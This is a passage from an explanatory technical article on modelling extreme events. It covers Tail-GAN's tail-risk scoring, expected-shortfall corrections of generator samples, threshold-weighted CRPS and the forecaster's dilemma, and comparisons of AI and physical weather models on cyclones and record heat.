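$$S(v,e,x) = \frac{W}{2}\big(\mathbf 1_{x\le v}-\alpha\big)(x^2-v^2) + \mathbf 1_{x\le v}\,e\,(v-x) + \alpha e\Big(\frac{e}{2}-v\Big).$$

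Here $\alpha$ is the level, such as 5%, and $\mathbf 1_{x\le v}$ is 1 if the outcome is at least as bad as $v$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the average score with respect to $v$ is $(P(X\le v)-\alpha)(e-Wv)$, which is zero when $v$ is the true value at risk. At that $v$, the derivative with respect to $e$ is zero when $e$ is the true expected shortfall. This point is a minimum only if the constant $W$ exceeds the ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk. For Pareto losses with a tail index of 1.5, that ratio is 3.

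### Training on the risks of chosen portfolios

Tail-GAN is a GAN trained on this score. Its generator produces price scenarios for several assets, and each of a set of benchmark strategies makes a gain or loss in each scenario. Some strategies hold a fixed portfolio, while others trade along the way, for example on the assumption that a trend will continue or that a price will return to its average. Tail-GAN's discriminator evaluates the scenarios by the value at risk and expected shortfall of these strategies, rather than by whether each scenario looks real, as an ordinary discriminator would.

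A proof in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu and colleagues, 2026) implies that the error in expected shortfall is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by the level. Cont and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for expected shortfall and the Wasserstein distance, when they argue that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by the usual distances and still have very different tail risks. But at the 1% level the bound allows an error 100 times as large as the distance, so there is still good reason to train on the tail directly.

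Cont and colleagues report accurate estimates of tail risk on synthetic and real market data. The scenarios also reproduced heavy tails and some of the dependence between assets and over time. They prove that, for any desired accuracy, some generator network reproduces the benchmark strategies' tail risks that closely, but this does not guarantee that training will find that network.

A generator can match the risk of every benchmark portfolio and still get the risk of other portfolios wrong. Suppose two assets each lose 10 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, and the benchmarks are the two assets held separately. Any generator with these probabilities gives both benchmarks the correct expected shortfall of 10 at the 5% level. But a portfolio split equally between the assets has an expected shortfall of 10 if they always crash together, 5.25 if they crash independently and 5 if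 they never crash together. Adding the split portfolio to the benchmarks would distinguish these cases.

A fixed portfolio's gain over a week depends only on the first and last prices, so it provides no information about the path between them. A trend-following strategy depends on the path, which helps explain why Cont and colleagues found dynamic strategies crucial for learning how prices move over time. Matching expected shortfall at every level for every possible fixed portfolio would determine the joint distribution of the assets' returns over the week, but no finite list of benchmarks does. For large numbers of assets, Cont and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of assets that account for most of the variation.

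### Moving samples with a penalty on expected shortfall

Gamage and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, apply expected shortfall to the output of a finished generator. They call their method fine-tuning, but it leaves the generator's network unchanged and moves its samples, so it is a post-hoc correction. Let $P$ be the target distribution and $Q$ the distribution of the moving samples. The method reduces

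$$F(Q) = D_L(Q\,\|\,P) + \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{ES}_P - \mathrm{ES}_Q\big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{ES}$ is the average distance from the origin among the most extreme fraction $p$ of samples. The first term compares whole distributions:

$$D_L(Q\,\|\,P) = \inf_\gamma\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\gamma\,\|\,P) + L\,W_1(Q,\gamma)\big\}.$$

The term measures the smallest total change needed to turn $P$ into $Q$ by first reweighting $P$ into an intermediate distribution $\gamma$ and then moving the samples of $\gamma$. Because samples can move, the term stays finite even where the generator has no samples, which is where importance weights fail. A network estimates how the term shifts each sample.

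On its own, this push often dies out before the tail is correct, because so few samples lie there. The penalty adds a push along the line from the origin,

$$\frac{2\lambda}{p}\,\big(\mathrm{ES}_P-\mathrm{ES}_Q\big)\,s(x)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $s(x)$ is close to 1 for the most extreme samples and close to 0 for the rest. The push continues as long as the two averages differ. It can also pull samples inwards if the generator's extremes are too large, which Radial Tail Repair cannot do. The penalty could not replace the first term, because infinitely many distributions have the same expected shortfall.

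In the experiments, $p$ was $3/N$ for $N$ samples, so the penalty acted on roughly the three most extreme samples. With the published settings, each step moves those samples by about a fifth of the remaining gap in expected shortfall. In a test on a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution with 5,000 samples, applying the penalty to the top three samples reduced the overall error from 7.13 to 1.08, while applying it to the top 750 reduced it only to 6.11.

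The main tests corrected the output of seven generators on four data sets, including monthly returns of 25 US stock portfolios and daily flow at 64 river gauges in the Ohio basin. The tail error is similar to the tail-coverage error used in the tests of Radial Tail Repair, but it is averaged over 20 thresholds from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile. The table gives the improvement as a geometric mean across the seven generators.

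| Data | Variables | Factor by which overall error fell | Factor by which tail error fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy distribution | 2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Neal's funnel (synthetic) | 2 | 25.9 | 14.7 |
| Stock portfolios | 25 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| River flow | 64 | 9.5 | 5.4 |

Errors fell in 55 of the 56 comparisons. Some of the largest reductions were for generators that started with very poor output. DLPM's overall error on river flow fell 668-fold, from 277 to 0.41, while that of t-EDM, the most accurate generator at the start, fell 2.2-fold.

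Tail-GAN, also one of the seven, had a tail error of 2.21 on the stock portfolios before correction, compared with 0.43 for t-EDM. But Gamage and colleagues had tuned t-EDM's tail index on this same error, and they note that Tail-GAN aims to reproduce portfolio risks rather than the whole distribution. The error also rises by 0.8 to 1.0 for each threshold that no generated sample passes, so Tail-GAN's error could be 2.21 just because none of its samples passed the last two or three thresholds.

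The large improvements are weak evidence of better forecasts, because the published errors measure the difference between the corrected samples and the same real data that guided the correction. The fit for the stock portfolios, for example, used all 1,182 months, so a method that copied those months would have had no error. A useful test would fit the correction to one set of years and measure the errors on another.

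New data matter here because the average of three extremes is very noisy. Gamage and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating expected shortfall that does not depend on the number of variables. But the bound is proportional to $1/p$, so with $p = 3/N$ it grows with the sample size. The Cauchy distribution has no true expected shortfall to estimate, since expected shortfall requires a finite mean, as *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) points out. In that case, the correction matches the three largest points that happened to be in the sample.

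### Why scoring only the extreme days rewards exaggeration

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, so they have developed scores for forecasts that take the form of a probability distribution. The most common is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the wind speed will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the observed speed, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1_{y\le z}\big)^2\,dz.$$

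Lower scores are better. If the forecast is exactly 10 metres per second and the observed speed is 20, the score is 10, which is the absolute error. If the forecast gives equal chances to 10 and 20, the score is 2.5 whichever occurs.

Scoring forecasts only on days when a storm occurred favours forecasters who exaggerate the risk, a problem meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose storms occur on 1% of days and nobody can tell in advance which. One forecaster gives a 1% chance every day and another says that a storm is certain every day. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a storm and 0 otherwise. On storm days alone, the first forecaster scores 0.98 and the second gets a perfect 0. Averaged over all days, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.99.

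The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by giving weight to values on the forecast scale instead of selecting days by their outcome:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1_{y\le z}\big)^2\,w(z)\,dz.$$

If $w(z)$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the score adds up the Brier scores for exceeding each speed above the threshold. It includes every day, even calm days on which the forecast gave a high chance of a storm. With a threshold of 12.5, the forecast with equal chances of 10 and 20 scores 1.875 whether the wind reaches 10 or 20.

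### Training on the weighted score

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, used this score to train models that forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. They compared a simple statistical model, a neural network that predicts the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero, and a generator that draws 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. About one observation in 40 exceeded 12.5 metres per second, the threshold for an extreme.

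A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, 10% of observations should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile. Tail calibration also requires the forecasts to give the correct overall frequency of wind speeds above a threshold. When the wind does exceed the threshold, the forecast distribution above it must be calibrated too.

All three models were reasonably well calibrated overall after training on the ordinary CRPS, but generally not in the tail. Wessel and colleagues trained the neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The resulting networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others severely miscalibrated. Choosing among them by average score would therefore leave calibration in the tail almost to chance.

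The researchers then added one of two terms to the loss. The first was the threshold-weighted CRPS multiplied by 5, which makes errors above the threshold count six times as much as errors below it. The second was a direct penalty on poor tail calibration. The table shows the change in calibration errors on the test data; negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Overall calibration error | Tail calibration error |
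|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Weighted score | +14% | −45% |
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | +187% | −65% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | −10% | −49% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +16% | −2% |
| Generator | Weighted score | −1% | −49% |
| Generator | Tail penalty | +42% | −57% |

The weighted score roughly halved the tail calibration error of every model and worsened overall calibration only for the simple model. The direct penalty worsened overall calibration more. It raised the simple model's overall calibration error by 187%, but that error was small to begin with, and Wessel and colleagues note that tail calibration improved by more in absolute terms.

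The probabilities of strong wind became better calibrated, but the models hardly improved at predicting which days would be windy. Training with the weighted score improved the threshold-weighted CRPS on the test data by only 0.1% to 0.4%, and training with the direct penalty made it 0.7% to 2.0% worse. The threshold was also moderate, because the authors wanted to study stronger winds but had too little data.

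### Removing the extremes from the training data

None of these tests shows how a model handles an event stronger than any in its training data. One way to test this is to delete the strongest events from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the deleted events. Comparing it with a second model trained on all the data shows how much of any failure is due to the deletion.

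*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines gray swans as plausible extreme events that nobody has yet observed. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, then tested them on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest. Removing the strong cyclones hardly changed the model's accuracy on global weather, but the model could no longer forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

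This version of FourCastNet is a deterministic forecaster that takes the current state of the atmosphere and returns a single prediction, so it is not a generator in the sense used in the earlier sections. The difference affects what a withheld-extreme test can show. A forecaster's input may contain signs of a coming cyclone. A generator without such an input can only imitate its training data, and if those data contain no loss above a certain level, a perfect imitation contains none either. If a generator does produce the missing extremes, they come from an assumption, such as a power-law tail. The test is then useful for checking whether that assumption suits these data, but it does not show that the network has learned anything about extremes.

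### Record-breaking heat and two kinds of forecast

Record-breaking weather sometimes provides a similar test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity, especially for heat. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), the researchers took this as evidence of a structural limit on how well AI weather models can extrapolate.

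The AI models in that comparison were also deterministic. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this made the comparison unfair. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 45 °C and a 90% chance of reaching 35 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 36 °C, so even a perfect model of this kind would not predict a record. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it does not average outcomes in this way.

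They therefore compared only forecasts made up of many possible outcomes. The AI models were WeatherGen, a diffusion model also known as GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS. Both are generators conditioned on the current weather. The physical forecast was the European Centre's ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions, which they tested both with and without statistical correction. The test covered temperatures over land worldwide in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day.

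| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Observed records divided by forecast records | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The AI models did best, and their probabilities for records were close to correct. The last column shows the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected physical ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but partly because it forecast about 39% more records than occurred, which a count of missed records alone would not show.

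The dilemma does not fully explain why HRES looked so good in the earlier study. On days with records, HRES was warmer than the average of the physical ensemble more than 80% of the time. If it were another member of that ensemble, this would happen about half the time, and its squared error on those days would be larger than that of the ensemble average. HRES must therefore either run warmer than the ensemble or contain some extra information about these days. We cannot tell which from scores on record days alone, because a forecast that is always too warm also scores well on those days.

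The study is good evidence that AI models do not generally fail on record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable. Forecasting a local record is also a milder test than forecasting strong cyclones after all of them have been removed from the training data. The same temperature may have occurred in a neighbouring place or another month, and some models were trained on data from after 2017. *Beyond the record* also tested probabilistic AI forecasts and likewise disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

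*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three existing probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), on 178 cyclones. Measured by the CRPS, the two models in operational use improved on the physical ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The training data for all three models include intense storms, so the study shows that they can forecast such storms, but not whether they could do so without having trained on any.

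### Who chooses the weights

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which outcomes count as extreme. With Tail-GAN, they do this by choosing the benchmark strategies. An investor who owns shares loses most in a market crash, while one who has bet against the same shares loses most in a sudden rally. A bank that trains Tail-GAN on its own portfolios will get scenarios suited to its own losses, not to those of its depositors or of taxpayers who might have to rescue it.

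The weather studies made this choice when they set their thresholds. The wind study used the same threshold at all stations, so exposed places provide more of the extremes. The heat study set a separate threshold for every place, month and time of day, which treats places equally but also counts a record-warm winter night as extreme even if it harms nobody. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge in the wind study that an event can exceed a threshold without having an impact.

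Defining the tail by storm strength can also leave out dangerous events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall, but worse for rare sudden turns. A moderate typhoon that turns unexpectedly towards a city may cost more than a stronger one that stays at sea.

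Alternatively, we can weight outcomes by the harm they do. If wind of speed $z$ causes damage $D(z)$, which rises with $z$, we set the weight $w(z)$ to the slope $D'(z)$. Substituting $u = D(z)$ in the integral turns the threshold-weighted CRPS for wind into the ordinary CRPS for damage. If damage grows with the cube of wind speed, for example, an error at 30 metres per second counts nine times as much as the same error at 10.

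This still requires a definition of harm. The following three events are hypothetical.

| Event | Loss in millions | Deaths | Loss as a share of victims' yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in a business district | 10,000 | 10 | 5% |
| Heatwave in a large city | 500 | 3,000 | 1% |
| Storm in a poor farming region | 100 | 50 | 80% |

An insurer that counts money would treat the flood as the tail event, while a health ministry that counts deaths would choose the heatwave. The storm is the worst event if each victim's loss is measured as a share of their income. A model scored on money lost could miss every storm of this kind and still score well, because the storm contributes less than 1% of the total monetary loss.

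Choosing the right measure takes more than statistics. A perfect forecast gets the best expected score under any of these weightings, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the weights. People who use a model for public decisions should therefore know who chose its weights, and its developers can publish scores under several definitions of harm. Steep weights also make the comparison less reliable, because a few events determine most of the score. If one flood accounts for most of the weighted loss in a test period, the top-ranked model may just have happened to forecast that flood well.
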